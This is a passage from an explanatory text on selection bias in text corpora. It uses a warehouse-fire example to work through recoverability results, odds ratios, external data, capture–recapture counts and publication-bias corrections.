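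Without selection, neither copying among the owners nor hidden common causes can explain this pattern. If knowing about the two buildings in between makes opposite corners independent, neither of those buildings can be a collider, so each must have an arrow pointing to at least one neighbour. This applies to both pairs of opposite corners, and so to all four buildings. There are only four links around the yard, and an arrow starts at only one end of a link, so each building must have exactly one outgoing arrow. The arrows then form a circle, which would make every owner's choice a cause of itself, and causal graphs can't contain such circles. Hidden common causes don't help, because they put arrowheads at both ends of a link.

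Knowing the order of events gives more chances to detect selection. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that later events can't cause earlier ones. An archive might record, for each warehouse, whether it had a flood in spring, a break-in in summer and a fire in autumn. Break-ins sometimes lead to fires, and floods and fires are also associated in the archive. Floods may cause fires by damaging the wiring, or the association may exist only because editors prefer to include buildings with two disasters.

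To tell these apart, look only at the warehouses that burned. If floods cause fires, fire is a collider between flood and break-in, so the two will be related among the burned buildings. If the editors' taste is the only link, the path is

flood → S ← fire ← break-in

and holding fire fixed blocks it, so floods and break-ins will be unrelated among the burned buildings. Zheng and colleagues prove that tests of this kind can identify every direct cause and every selected pair in a sequence, given a large sample, no hidden common causes and a list of conditions that exclude awkward arrangements. A second theorem allows hidden common causes under stricter conditions. They tried the method on synthetic data and on music, where composers choose notes for how they go together.

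The method of Zheng and colleagues would not help with the warehouse corpus, because it assumes that each selection variable depends on at least two of the observed variables, and the warehouse rule depends on fire alone. The method also finds which arrows run into S but not the recording probabilities, so a fire rate could remain unknown even after selection is detected. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Kaltenpoth and Vreeken that tests a whole dataset for selection, but it needs assumptions about the mathematical form of the distributions. For most text, then, the analyst has to identify the arrows into S from knowledge of writers and editors.

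### Three recording rules

Here is what three different rules would record from the same 10,000 warehouses.

| Recording depends on | Old, fire | Old, no fire | New, fire | New, no fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring only | 50 | 950 | 8 | 792 |
| Fire only | 90 | 95 | 72 | 396 |
| Both | 90 | 95 | 36 | 396 |

**Wiring only.** A trade journal on rewiring might cover half of the buildings with old wiring and a tenth of those with new wiring, whether or not they burn. Fire and S are then independent given wiring, so the fire rates pass the test. The corpus contains 50 fires in 1,000 old-wiring buildings and 8 in 800 new-wiring ones, which gives the correct rates of 5% and 1%. The ratio and difference of the two rates are therefore also correct.

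The overall fire rate in the journal is 58 in 1,800, or 3.2%, but the true rate is 1.8%. The journal's rate is too high because old-wiring buildings make up more than half of its coverage and only a fifth of the region. Theorem 1 covers this case too. When nothing is held fixed, the path S ← wiring → fire is open. The journal also overstates the share of fires that happen in old-wiring buildings, which is 86% in its coverage and 55.6% in the region.

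**Fire only.** In the original corpus, both fire rates fail the test. But Theorem 1 applies with the roles swapped, so the corpus preserves old wiring's share among the burned warehouses (55.6%) and among the undamaged ones (19.3%). An analyst can therefore learn the makeup of each group but not its size. The risk ratio, which is the fire rate for old wiring divided by the rate for new, depends on those sizes, so it falls from 5 in the population to 3.16 in the corpus.

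Suppose reporters blame old wiring for fires and find other fires dull, so they cover a fire in a new-wiring building with probability 0.45 instead of 0.90. Both wiring and fire then have arrows to S, and neither kind of conditional probability passes the test. Old wiring's share of fires appears to be 71%. The apparent risk ratio is 5.8, which is closer to the true value of 5 than under the fire-only rule, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

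The 19.3% can still be recovered here, because these reporters treat all undamaged buildings alike. The graph can't show this, because an arrow from wiring to S doesn't indicate which buildings' wiring affects S. Theorem 1 uses only the arrows, so an analyst who knows more about the selection rule can sometimes recover more.

### The odds ratio

Under the original recording rule, the odds ratio for fire between old and new wiring is the same in the corpus as in the region. In the region, the odds of fire are 100/1,900 for old wiring and 80/7,920 for new, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 5.21. In the corpus, the odds are 90/95 and 72/396, and their ratio is again 5.21. Selection by fire multiplied both odds by 18, so the factor cancels. It doesn't cancel in the risk ratio, because each risk is the number of fires divided by the total for that kind of wiring, and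 selection changes the two totals by different factors.

For any recording rule, write ρ for the recording probability of each kind of building. Then

$$\text{OR}_{\text{corpus}}=\text{OR}_{\text{population}}\times\frac{\rho(\text{old, fire})\;\rho(\text{new, no fire})}{\rho(\text{old, no fire})\;\rho(\text{new, fire})}$$

The fraction equals 1 if ρ depends only on wiring or only on fire. Under the rule that depends on both, the fraction is (0.90 × 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.45) = 2, and the odds ratio doubles to 10.4.

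The fraction can also equal 1 when both variables affect selection, provided that their effects multiply. If old wiring doubled a building's chance of coverage whether or not it burned, the odds ratio would still be 5.21. But a diagram with two arrows into S doesn't show whether the effects multiply, so that has to be added as a numerical assumption.

The odds ratio is also symmetric. Comparing the odds of old wiring among burned and undamaged buildings, (100/80)/(1,900/7,920), gives the same 5.21. Because of this symmetry, the odds ratio can be recovered under either of two conditions, which Bareinboim and Pearl state as S is independent of X given Y, or S is independent of Y given X. Recovering P(y | x) requires the second condition.

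They cite, among others, a 1951 paper on cancers of the lung, breast and cervix by the statistician Jerome Cornfield. *Jerome Cornfield's Contributions to Epidemiology*, a review of his work, credits him with developing the odds ratio from case-control studies as an estimate of relative risk. Cornfield explained in a later paper that few people get any one disease in a given year, so researchers who wait for cases must follow large numbers of people, usually for several years. A case-control study avoids the wait by selecting people according to whether they already have the disease. The disease rates can't be recovered from such a sample alone, but the selection doesn't change the odds ratio.

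For rare outcomes the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, which is usually what people want to know. If p is the population fire rate for new wiring,

$$\text{RR}=\frac{\text{OR}}{1-p+p\cdot\text{OR}}$$

With p at 1%, an odds ratio of 5.21 corresponds to a risk ratio of 5. So a reader of the fire-only corpus who wants the relative risk of old wiring should compute the odds ratio, 5.21, rather than use the documents' own risk ratio of 3.16. This relies on knowing that fires are rare in the region, which the reader can't learn from the corpus, where a quarter of the warehouses burned. Without that knowledge, the reader can still tell which wiring is more dangerous, but the risk ratio could be anything between 1 and 5.21.

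Sometimes the odds ratio can be recovered only within subgroups. Bareinboim and Pearl discuss a dispute from the 1970s over whether oestrogen causes cancer of the womb lining. Oestrogen can cause bleeding, and some suspected that bleeding led women to see their doctors, so that women on oestrogen were over-represented in the data and the effect looked too large. Their remedy is to compute the odds ratio among women with the same bleeding status. This works if bleeding and cancer are unrelated among women with the same oestrogen use, and if oestrogen affects selection only through bleeding and cancer.

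A warehouse example shows how large such an error can be. Half of the buildings with old wiring and a tenth of those with new wiring have power cuts, which are otherwise unrelated to fires. Inspectors record 90% of burned buildings, 20% of undamaged buildings with power cuts and 5% of undamaged buildings without them. The odds ratio between old wiring and fire is then 2.7 in the whole corpus, about half the true value. It equals the true value, 5.21, when calculated separately for buildings with and without power cuts, so an analyst can recover it from the corpus alone if the documents mention power cuts.

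In general, when X affects Y, each variable downstream of X and upstream of S, as well as S itself, must be separable either from X given Y or from Y given X, conditioning on other variables if necessary. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the odds ratio is recoverable if and only if their version of this condition holds. *A simple criterion for controlling selection bias* (2013) simplifies the check. If the graph contains certain paths, recovery is impossible. Otherwise, a single d-separation test determines whether the odds ratio is recoverable.

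### Outcomes together with their causes

Analysts often want a joint distribution rather than a single conditional probability, such as how fires, wiring and careless tenants occur together. Corollary 2 in the 2014 paper by Bareinboim and colleagues addresses this for an outcome Y and the variables upstream of it. Let Z contain S and any variables upstream of S but not of Y, and let A contain the causes of Y that send arrows directly into Z. The joint distribution of Y and its remaining causes, given A, is recoverable if and only if Y is not upstream of S.

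Suppose that wiring and careless tenants both cause fires, and the trade journal chooses buildings by wiring alone. Then Z is S, and A is wiring. From the journal, an analyst can recover P(fire, tenant | wiring), which gives how often old-wiring buildings have careless tenants and how often they burn with and without them. The analyst can't recover only how common each kind of wiring is. In the original corpus, fire affects S, so P(fire, tenant | wiring) can't be recovered, including the share of old-wiring buildings with careless tenants.

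The overall rate P(y) can be recovered only if A is also empty. Recording must then be unaffected by the outcome and share no cause with it. News coverage will rarely meet that standard, since a building's size or location can easily affect both its risk of fire and a reporter's interest in it.

The last table compares the three recording rules with even-handed recording. Bold figures match the region.

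| Recording depends on | Fire rate, old wiring | Fire rate, new wiring | Overall fire rate | Old wiring's share of fires | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | **5%** | **1%** | **1.8%** | **55.6%** | **5** | **5.21** |
| Wiring only | **5%** | **1%** | 3.2% | 86.2% | **5** | **5.21** |
| Fire only | 48.6% | 15.4% | 24.8% | **55.6%** | 3.16 | **5.21** |
| Both | 48.6% | 8.3% | 20.4% | 71.4% | 5.84 | 10.4 |

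## Adding measurements that were not selected

When recording depends on fire alone, the corpus gives the correct share of old wiring among burned warehouses and among undamaged ones, but not the fire rates. An analyst can recover those rates, 5% and 1%, by adding one figure from outside the corpus, such as the fire brigade's count that 180 of the region's 10,000 warehouses burned.

Bareinboim and colleagues extend their definition of recoverability to cover such figures. Let M be the variables that the documents report, and let T be the variables that someone has measured across the whole population, for instance in a census. Then P(y | x) is s-recoverable with external data if, for every two distributions compatible with the graph,

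$$P_1(m\mid S=1)=P_2(m\mid S=1)>0 \;\text{ and }\; P_1(t)=P_2(t)>0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P_1(y\mid x)=P_2(y\mid x)$$

With a census added, P(y | x) is unrecoverable only if two worlds that disagree about it produce both the same corpus and the same census. The alternative region in the previous section produced the same 653 documents as the original, but it had 2,481 fires, so the brigade's count rules it out. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, call this practice of combining datasets with different origins through a causal model "data fusion".

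### Measuring what writers respond to

Theorem 2 of the 2014 paper gives one condition under which external data are enough. Suppose that the documents report some set of variables C along with X and Y, that the external data report C along with X, and that holding C and X fixed blocks every path between Y and S. Then

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c,S=1)\,P(c\mid x)$$

The formula splits the population by the value of C. Selection changes the sizes of the parts but not the rate of y within each part, so the rates can be estimated from the corpus, but the sizes have to come from outside the corpus. In the earlier example, where writers chose warehouses by district, C is the district.

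The theorem can also apply when the outcome affects recording, as long as it does so through something that the analyst can measure. Suppose that reporters follow the fire brigade's sirens:

wiring → fire → call-out → S

They cover half of the buildings that had a call-out and a tenth of the rest. The brigade misses some fires and attends some false alarms, so the old-wiring warehouses look like this.

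| Old-wiring warehouses | Region, fire | Region, no fire | Corpus, fire | Corpus, no fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-out | 90 | 190 | 45 | 95 |
| No call-out | 10 | 1,710 | 1 | 171 |

The corpus has 46 fires in 312 buildings, an apparent rate of 14.7%. The rate is 32.1% (45 in 140) among buildings with a call-out and 0.58% (1 in 172) among the others, and both rates match those in the region. According to the brigade's log, 14% of old-wiring warehouses had a call-out, so the estimated overall fire rate is 0.14 × 32.1% + 0.86 × 0.58%, or 5%. The analyst doesn't need to know that reporters cover half of the buildings with a call-out and a tenth of the others. But reporters must cover some buildings of each kind. If they covered only buildings with a call-out, the corpus would contain no evidence about the ten fires that the brigade missed.

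Theorem 2 requires a log of the wiring in each building the brigade visited, which few brigades would keep. In this graph, call-outs separate both wiring and fire from S, so by a corollary in the same paper, the corpus and the total number of call-outs are enough.

Twenty candidate variables form over a million possible sets, so searching for a suitable C could take a long time. Theorem 3 replaces the search with one test. The analyst takes every variable that both sources measure and that directly or indirectly causes X, Y or S, adds X, and checks whether this set d-separates Y from S. If it doesn't, no other choice of C will. The analyst can ignore next year's insurance premium, for example, because the fire affects it but it has no effect on coverage.

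Measuring more variables doesn't guarantee that the population statistics can be recovered. Bareinboim and colleagues draw a graph in which two well-chosen measurements are sufficient, but replacing one of them with two others leaves a path open. X is a collider on that path, as wiring was when neglectful owners caused both old wiring and fires.

Unlike Theorem 1, which settles every case without external data, Theorem 2 gives only a sufficient condition. One could try to extend it by recovering the weights P(c | x) from the corpus with the help of a second set of variables, then a third, and so on. Theorem 4 shows that when X is known for the population and Y isn't, this recovers nothing that Theorem 2 doesn't. That still doesn't prove the condition necessary.

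### Knowing how many warehouses burned

In the original warehouse graph, an arrow runs directly from fire to S. No set of variables can block a direct arrow, so Theorem 2 never applies. The brigade's total works by a different route, which starts from the two shares that the corpus preserves. Old wiring makes up 55.56% of the burned warehouses and 19.35% of the undamaged ones. With 1.8% of all warehouses burning, Bayes' rule gives

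$$P(\text{fire}\mid\text{old})=\frac{0.5556\times 0.018}{0.5556\times 0.018+0.1935\times 0.982}=\frac{0.010}{0.200}=5\%$$

The same calculation with the shares of new wiring gives 1%. The 2014 paper covers this case in Corollary 3, which requires wiring to be independent of S given fire.

Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018), in *Identification of Causal Effect in the Presence of Selection Bias*, state a more general version of the step. Let T<sub>0</sub> be the variables with external data and T′ any others that are independent of S given T<sub>0</sub>. Then

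$$P(t',t_0)=P(t'\mid t_0,S=1)\,P(t_0)$$

Here T<sub>0</sub> is fire, and T′ can include anything in the documents that affects recording only through fire, such as the roof or the tenant. A single total therefore corrects all of these. There were 180 fires, so each of the 162 documents about fires stands for 1.11 warehouses, and each of the other 491 documents stands for 20. These weights are 1/0.90 and 1/0.05, so the total also lets us calculate the recording rule.

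Small errors in the total cause only small errors in the estimates. If the brigade's count is 10% too high, the estimate for old wiring is 5.5% instead of 5%. A mistake in the graph causes larger errors. If reporters cover fires in new-wiring buildings half as often, as in the third rule of the previous section, the same calculation gives 6.3% for old wiring and 0.65% for new.

Further data can fix some of these cases. If coverage also depends on district, and district affects wiring, the analyst needs the number of burned and undamaged warehouses in each district. If wiring and fire both affect coverage but their effects multiply, the odds ratio in the corpus is still correct, at 5.21. Only one table with 180 fires and 2,000 old-wiring buildings has that odds ratio, so those two separate totals are enough.

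### Knowing how many warehouses have old wiring

Now suppose that nobody has counted the fires, but a building survey shows that 20% of all warehouses have old wiring. That 20% must be an average of the shares among burned and undamaged buildings, weighted by the unknown fire rate p:

$$0.2 = 0.5556\,p + 0.1935\,(1-p)$$

The solution is p = 1.8%, and Bayes' rule then gives 5% and 1% as before.

This route is much more sensitive to errors than the first. Fires are so rare that old wiring is almost as common among undamaged warehouses as among all warehouses, and the calculation depends on the gap between 19.35% and 20%. If the survey had found 20.5%, p would be 3.2% and the fire rate for old wiring 8.6%. A survey result of 19% would make p negative, which would at least show that the survey or the graph was wrong. An error in the 19.35%, which comes from a limited number of documents, matters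 about as much as an error in the survey.

It also fails completely if wiring and fire are unrelated. Suppose that 5% of both kinds of warehouse burn and that writers follow the usual rule. Fires then make up 48.6% of the documents for each kind, and old wiring is 20% of both the corpus and the region. A region where 48.6% of both kinds burn and writers cover all warehouses evenly would produce the same figures. Both regions are consistent with the graph, so the fire rate is not s-recoverable.

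*Recovering from Selection Bias using Marginal Structure in Discrete Models* (Evans and Didelez, 2015) uses a weaker requirement that fits this case. A quantity is *generically identifiable* if the data determine it except in a negligible set of special cases, such as exact independence. The paper's results also show that a known share for a variable with two values supplies one equation, which is enough to find one unknown rate. If the analyst wanted separate rates for small and large fires, the share of old wiring would not be enough, because it would give one equation for two unknowns.

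Evans and Didelez replace the known population share with a structural assumption, for example that two variables are independent in the population. Suppose that careless tenants are equally common in warehouses with old and new wiring across the region, and that the 653 documents also describe the tenants.

| Documents | Fire, careless | Fire, careful | No fire, careless | No fire, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
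| Old wiring | 72 | 18 | 46 | 49 |
| New wiring | 36 | 36 | 198 | 198 |

In new-wiring buildings, half of the tenants are careless whether or not there was a fire, so half are careless overall, whatever the fire rate. By assumption, half of the tenants in old-wiring buildings are careless too. The careless share is 80% in the old-wiring buildings that burned and 48.4% in those that didn't. These shares average to 50% only if 5% of old-wiring buildings burned, which is the correct rate, found without any outside number.

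In general the equation is quadratic and can have two solutions. Evans and Didelez show that when every variable has two values, there is exactly one solution if the association runs in opposite directions in the burned and undamaged groups. It does here, since old wiring goes with careless tenants in the burned buildings and very slightly with careful tenants in the undamaged ones. But they warn that the method becomes unstable when the associations are weak and adds little when the outcome is very rare. If careless tenants actually occupied 51% of old-wiring buildings, the fire rate for those buildings would be 8.2%, so the 5% figure is reliable only if the equality holds almost exactly.

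### Registers and censuses inside the corpus

External data can already be in the archive. A web crawl collects fire services' annual reports, census tables and building registers along with the news, and one such page can contain the total that 653 documents about individual warehouses can't supply. An annual report describes all 10,000 warehouses, so the analyst has to read the figure in it instead of counting it as one more observation, like a news report.

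A table of this kind is unselected with respect to fire if it meets two conditions. First, whether a warehouse is in the table must not depend on whether it burned, or on anything related to burning. A register that every owner must join by law meets this condition if owners comply, and so does a random survey. Second, whether the table reaches the corpus must not depend on the numbers in it. A table that a statistics office publishes every year, whatever the result, meets this condition. A web filter that deletes pages with little prose might remove the table, but the deletion would not depend on the fire count, so the analyst would lose the figure rather than get a wrong one.

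Records made before the outcome have the advantage that the outcome can't influence their contents. A fire can't change an electrical certificate issued the year before, but it can affect whether the certificate appears online, since a journalist investigating the fire might publish it. An analyst estimating the share of old wiring should therefore use the inspectors' full archive and leave out certificates that appear only in news stories.

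Sensor logs can also provide unselected measurements. A thermometer that records the temperature every hour produces as much text about an uneventful day as about any other. But the log becomes selected if the operator keeps only the alarm records, or if a fire destroys the device before it transmits.

Official records can be incomplete. Dufournet, Lanoy and colleagues (2016) describe the under-reporting of road crashes as a well-recognised problem in *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology*, with serious crashes more likely to be recorded. Fire records could have the same fault. If the brigade attends 90% of fires and counts only those, the corrected rate for old wiring falls from 5% to 4.5%.

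Other faults arise even if the original table is complete:

- *Selective quotation.* Newspapers may repeat the official figure only in bad years. If 1.2% of warehouses burn in quiet years and 2.4% in bad ones, an analyst who relies on the quoted figure will estimate 6.6% for old wiring.
- *Definitions that don't match.* The brigade might count 270 incidents because it includes 90 cases of smoke without damage, which the news documents record as uneventful years. The estimate is then 7.4%.
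- *Old dates.* Owners replace wiring over time. A survey from when 25% of warehouses had old wiring, combined with the current corpus, would put the region's overall fire rate at 15.6%.

An analyst can look for some of these faults in the text. A missing year in a series of annual reports leaves a visible gap, as does a missing number in a register with numbered entries, but a warehouse that no one wrote about does not. Whether a register covers everyone is still an assumption about how officials compiled it, just as the arrows into S are assumptions about writers. Audits and legal requirements can support the assumption. Whether a text predictor uses such a page is a separate question.

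### The effect of changing the wiring

Correcting the 5% and 1% for selection leaves any confounding in place. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a building's age affected both its wiring and its roof, and that the 180 fires divide as follows.

| All warehouses | Timber roof | Other roof |
|---|---|---|
| Old wiring | 96 fires in 1,600 (6%) | 4 fires in 400 (1%) |
| New wiring | 50 fires in 2,000 (2.5%) | 30 fires in 6,000 (0.5%) |

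P(fire | do(old)) is the fire rate if every warehouse had old wiring. If the roof is the only other thing that makes old-wiring buildings riskier, back-door adjustment gives this rate by comparing buildings with the same roof and then averaging over all roofs. Since 36% of warehouses have timber roofs, the rate would be 0.36 × 6% + 0.64 × 1%, or 2.8%. With new wiring everywhere, it would be 1.2%. Wiring therefore accounts for 1.6 of the 4 percentage points between the two groups.

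Bareinboim and colleagues adapt this adjustment to selected data. Let Z be a set of variables that the corpus reports and the census also covers. Besides blocking the back-door paths, Z must separate the outcome from S once X is fixed. The effect is then

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z,S=1)\,P(z)$$

The formula resembles Theorem 2, but its weights are P(z) instead of P(c | x). To use it, we need to know how common each type of roof is in the population, but not how common old wiring is.

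Suppose a roofing magazine covers half of the warehouses with timber roofs and a tenth of the others, whether or not they burn. The fire rate in its documents is correct for each combination of roof and wiring. But 74% of the buildings it covers have timber roofs, compared with 36% in the census. Averaging over roofs with the magazine's share gives fire rates of 4.7% and 2.0% for the two kinds of wiring, a difference of 2.7 points. Using the census share gives the correct difference of 1.6 points.

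Variables that the wiring affects need more care. If old wiring causes power cuts, and power cuts cause fires, rewiring would prevent some fires by making power cuts rarer. Weighting by the overall frequency of power cuts would hide that part of the benefit. The criterion from 2014 excludes such variables unless they are unrelated to the outcome given X and the other adjustment variables. Hafer and Marx relax this by averaging over power cuts separately for each kind of wiring and roof, and then averaging over roofs. Their method requires external data that include the wiring.

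Hafer and Marx turn the formula into a two-step regression for continuous outcomes. They build on a method by Boeken and colleagues that fits a model to the selected data, uses it to predict an outcome for everyone in the external data, and fits a second model to the predictions. That earlier method didn't handle confounding. Hafer and Marx show that, in the linear case without confounding, their estimator agrees with the earlier one on average and varies less. They also cite concurrent work from 2025 by de Aguas and colleagues on binary treatments.

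Experiments need similar corrections when the participants are selected. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the example of a drug trial that recruits severely ill patients with probability 70% and mildly ill ones with probability 30%. If the two groups are equally common, 70% of the participants are severely ill. A drug that cured 40% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones would then appear to cure 52% of patients, but the true figure would be 60%. Researchers could correct this if they knew how common severe illness is among all patients.

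Adjustment alone is not enough for the original warehouse corpus because fire affects S directly. Correa and colleagues test for this by deleting the first arrow on every causal path from X to Y. If Y and S are still connected, the effect cannot be recovered from the corpus alone. The warehouse corpus fails this test because deleting the arrow from wiring to fire leaves the arrow from fire to S. Adding the brigade's total makes the effect recoverable here too, if the roof affects recording only through fire. Weighting the documents by 1.11 and 20 then reproduces the whole roof table, and ordinary adjustment gives the effect.

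For more complicated graphs, Bareinboim and Tian's *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* gives an algorithm that works from selected data alone. Correa and colleagues proved that when this algorithm fails, so does every other method that uses only the graph and the corpus. They added a second algorithm that uses external data and recovers more effects than adjustment formulas can. They proved that its answers are correct but left open whether it finds every recoverable effect.

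### All warehouses or only the recorded ones

The 2.7 points from the roofing magazine are the true average effect for the buildings in the magazine, but not for the region. Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, define the two effects separately. In their example, a government subsidises fitness centres and measures the benefit through an online health survey. The respondents are mostly well-off people who could already afford to exercise, so the effect among them is much smaller than in the country as a whole.

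Selection can create new confounding within the corpus, so the analyst may be unable to estimate the effect among recorded units even with data on all of them. Qiu and colleagues show that this confounding can make an adjustment that works in the population fail among the selected units. This problem does not arise for the magazine because wiring has no direct or indirect influence on which buildings it covers.

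The original corpus has the same problem. In the earlier example, where wiring explained the whole difference in fire rates, new wiring would have lowered the rate among the recorded old-wiring buildings from 48.6% to 9.7%, a fall of 39 points. Comparing them with the new-wiring buildings in the corpus gives a difference of 33 points, even though nothing confounds the comparison in the region. Dufournet and colleagues reach the same conclusion about studies of drivers in severe crashes. Alcohol leads people to drive faster, and speed makes a crash more severe, so the odds ratio between drinking and responsibility is not a causal effect for drivers in general or for the drivers in the data.

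Qiu and colleagues also show that assumptions about the shape of a distribution can sometimes replace external data, even when the outcome affects selection. Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution and every unit has at least a 5% chance of being in the sample. Selection can then change the relative frequency of two values by a factor of at most 20. Two normal distributions with the same spread but different means differ by ever larger factors in their tails, so no such selection could make one look like the other. In a test on health records with simulated outcomes, their estimators substantially reduced the bias but did not remove it. This approach might help with a continuous quantity such as the cost of fire damage, if its distribution has a known form. Whether a warehouse burns is a binary outcome with no tail to examine, so estimating the fire rate still requires a figure such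 as the brigade's 180 or knowledge of the recording rule.

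## Estimating the recording rule from the texts themselves

An analyst who can't find the brigade's total could try to estimate the recording rule instead. The corpus and the causal graph don't determine the rule, so the analyst has to make a further assumption, such as that two newspapers choose their stories independently or that the costs of fires follow a bell curve. Ecologists, economists and statisticians have methods that turn such assumptions into estimates, mostly for data other than text.

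### Fires that two outlets both covered

Ecologists use capture–recapture to count animals that they can't see all at once. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. Two news outlets can take the place of the two catches. Suppose that a newspaper covered 108 of the fires in the corpus and a radio station's website covered 90, with 54 in common. The newspaper covered 54 of the website's 90 fires, or 60%. If the outlets choose fires independently, the newspaper also covered 60% of all fires, so the total is

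$$\hat N=\frac{n_A\,n_B}{n_{AB}}=\frac{108\times 90}{54}=180$$

This is the true number. The whole corpus contains 162 fires, so the recording probability for a fire is 162/180, or 0.90, which is also correct.

The calculation gives too low a total if one outlet copies the other. The website might still cover 90 fires but take many of them from the newspaper, so that 72 appear in both. The estimate is then 108 × 90 / 72, or 135. An analyst with the whole corpus would notice the mistake, because the corpus contains 162 different fires, but someone with only these two outlets would see 126 fires and have no reason to doubt a total of 135.

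Outlets can also share too many fires without copying each other. Suppose that half of the 180 fires are large. The newspaper covers 80% of the large fires and 40% of the small ones, and the website covers two-thirds of the large and one-third of the small. The newspaper still has 108 fires and the website 90, but they now share 60, so the estimate is 162. The corpus also contains 162 fires, so the analyst would conclude that writers had missed no fires. Applying the formula to large and small fires separately gives the correct answer of 90 each.

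Researchers have used the same idea to estimate deaths in armed conflicts. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies it to migrants who died at sea. The data come from the International Organization for Migration's Missing Migrants Project, which recorded 1,562 fatal incidents between 2014 and 2025, with 25,712 people dead or missing. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four groups: international organisations, governments, non-governmental organisations and the media.

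These groups are not independent. Media reports may draw on government press releases, and a large shipwreck can attract several kinds of source. Zens and Sigman therefore assume that incidents fall into hidden classes and that the sources are independent only within a class. This extends the split between large and small fires to cases where nobody knows in advance which incidents belong together. Their 95% intervals for the true totals are 2,200 to 2,591 incidents and 30,426 to 39,172 deaths. They also estimate that an incident with few deaths had about a 60% chance of appearing in at least one source, while one with more deaths had an 80% to 90% chance.

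A single team compiled the list of sources for every incident, which could cause another error. If the team found a United Nations report but did not note a newspaper report of the same shipwreck, the overlap would look too small and the estimated total would be too high. Analysts of text make a similar error if they don't notice that two articles describe the same fire. If they missed 18 of the 54 matches between the newspaper and the website, they would estimate 270 fires.

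Additional sources let an analyst test some forms of dependence, but one assumption always remains untestable because it concerns events that no source recorded. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show how much the estimate can depend on this assumption by reanalysing four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999. Together the lists record 4,400 deaths. The American Bar Association's list has 1,528 deaths and Human Rights Watch's has 685, with 108 on both. If those two lists are independent, the formula gives 9,691 deaths. An earlier analysis instead made a hard-to-interpret assumption about ratios of odds ratios across all four lists, which leads to an estimate of 16,941.

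Even the simpler assumption is doubtful. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview people partly from reports of violations, so the deaths on its list may have been more likely to reach the other list too. If their odds of doing so were 1.4 times as high, the estimate rises from 9,691 to 12,942. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against producing any estimate when the context doesn't justify an assumption.

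They also prove that lists alone can determine a model with hidden classes only if there are at least twice as many lists as classes, so four lists can support at most two classes. In the migrant study, Zens and Sigman allow up to 100 classes, although their method favours a small number. Their model also uses the number of deaths in each incident, which the theorem doesn't cover, so it may still give the right answer. But the width of their interval doesn't reflect uncertainty about whether sources are independent within each class.

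Dependence between lists matters less when the lists are nearly complete, though it can still widen the range of estimates. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* compares three lists that together contained 69 deaths up to the end of February 2019. The estimated number of unlisted deaths is 2 if the lists are independent, but 16 in a model where one list is related to both of the others. Averaging over the candidate models gives a total of 75 deaths, with a 95% interval of 71 to 100.

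For the warehouses, a perfect count of the 180 fires would not be enough to calculate the fire rate, because the analyst also needs the number of warehouses. In principle, the analyst could apply capture–recapture to the uneventful years too. But writers record only 5% of these, so two independent sources with 250 uneventful years each would share about six. If they shared four by chance, the estimate would be 15,600 undamaged warehouses, and if they shared nine, it would be 6,900. The true number is 9,820. The sources are also unlikely to be independent, since inspectors and trade magazines visit different kinds of building. And if nobody ever writes about some warehouses unless they burn, the analyst cannot use the overlap to estimate how many of those exist. The analyst needs a known total, such as the 10,000 buildings on a property register.

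### Results that journals leave out

Scientific journals select results somewhat as newspapers select fires. The tendency to publish some findings more readily than others, especially statistically significant ones, is called publication bias. A finding is usually called significant if its z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above 1.96 or below −1.96. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) treats the chance of publication as an unknown function p of the result. This function is a recording rule, and the paper gives two ways to estimate it.

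The first uses replications, in which researchers repeat published studies with the same methods on new samples. Imagine that scientists ran every study twice. A significant result followed by an insignificant one would be exactly as common as the reverse, say 100 pairs of each. If journals publish all significant first results but only a tenth of the insignificant ones, the published studies will include 100 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second. The imbalance reveals the factor of ten. In general, if f(b, a) is how often a published result b has a replication result a, then

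$$\frac{f(b,a)}{f(a,b)}=\frac{p(b)}{p(a)}$$

This requires that selection depend only on the original result. It would fail if journals published replications only when they contradicted the original.

The method determines p "up to scale": it gives ratios of publication probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. If journals halved their output at random, the same calculation would still give ten. The ratio is enough to find a fire rate, though, even without the total number of warehouses. If an analyst knew only that fires were 18 times as likely to be recorded as uneventful years, they could divide the 162 recorded fires by 18 to get 9. Nine fires to 491 uneventful years is a rate of 1.8%, which is correct. The method does not give the total number of fires, which capture–recapture does, though without giving the rate.

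One could apply the replication method to warehouses by visiting all 653 recorded buildings a year later to see which had burned since. If each building's risk stayed the same, about 174 warehouses in the region would have a fire in the first year and none in the second, and about 174 would have the reverse. Writers chose the buildings by the first year alone, so the corpus would contain about 157 of the first group and just under 9 of the second, a ratio of 18. This method needs new measurements, but only for recorded buildings. The assumption of constant risk is weak because owners often demolish or rewire a building after a fire. Nine cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

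With three or more outcomes, the ratios can be compared with each other to check the assumptions. If large fires are four times as likely to be recorded as small ones, and small ones five times as likely as quiet years, comparing large fires directly with quiet years should give a ratio of twenty. A different ratio means that something in the model is wrong.

The second method needs only the original studies, as long as they differ in precision. Suppose every study estimates the same effect, whose true size is 1. Large studies with a standard error of 0.2 nearly always find a significant effect, so selection barely affects their average, which is close to the true size. Only about 17% of small studies with a standard error of 1 should reach significance. If 67% of the published small studies are significant, the odds of significance are ten times what they would be without selection, so journals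 must be ten times as likely to publish a significant result as a nonsignificant one.

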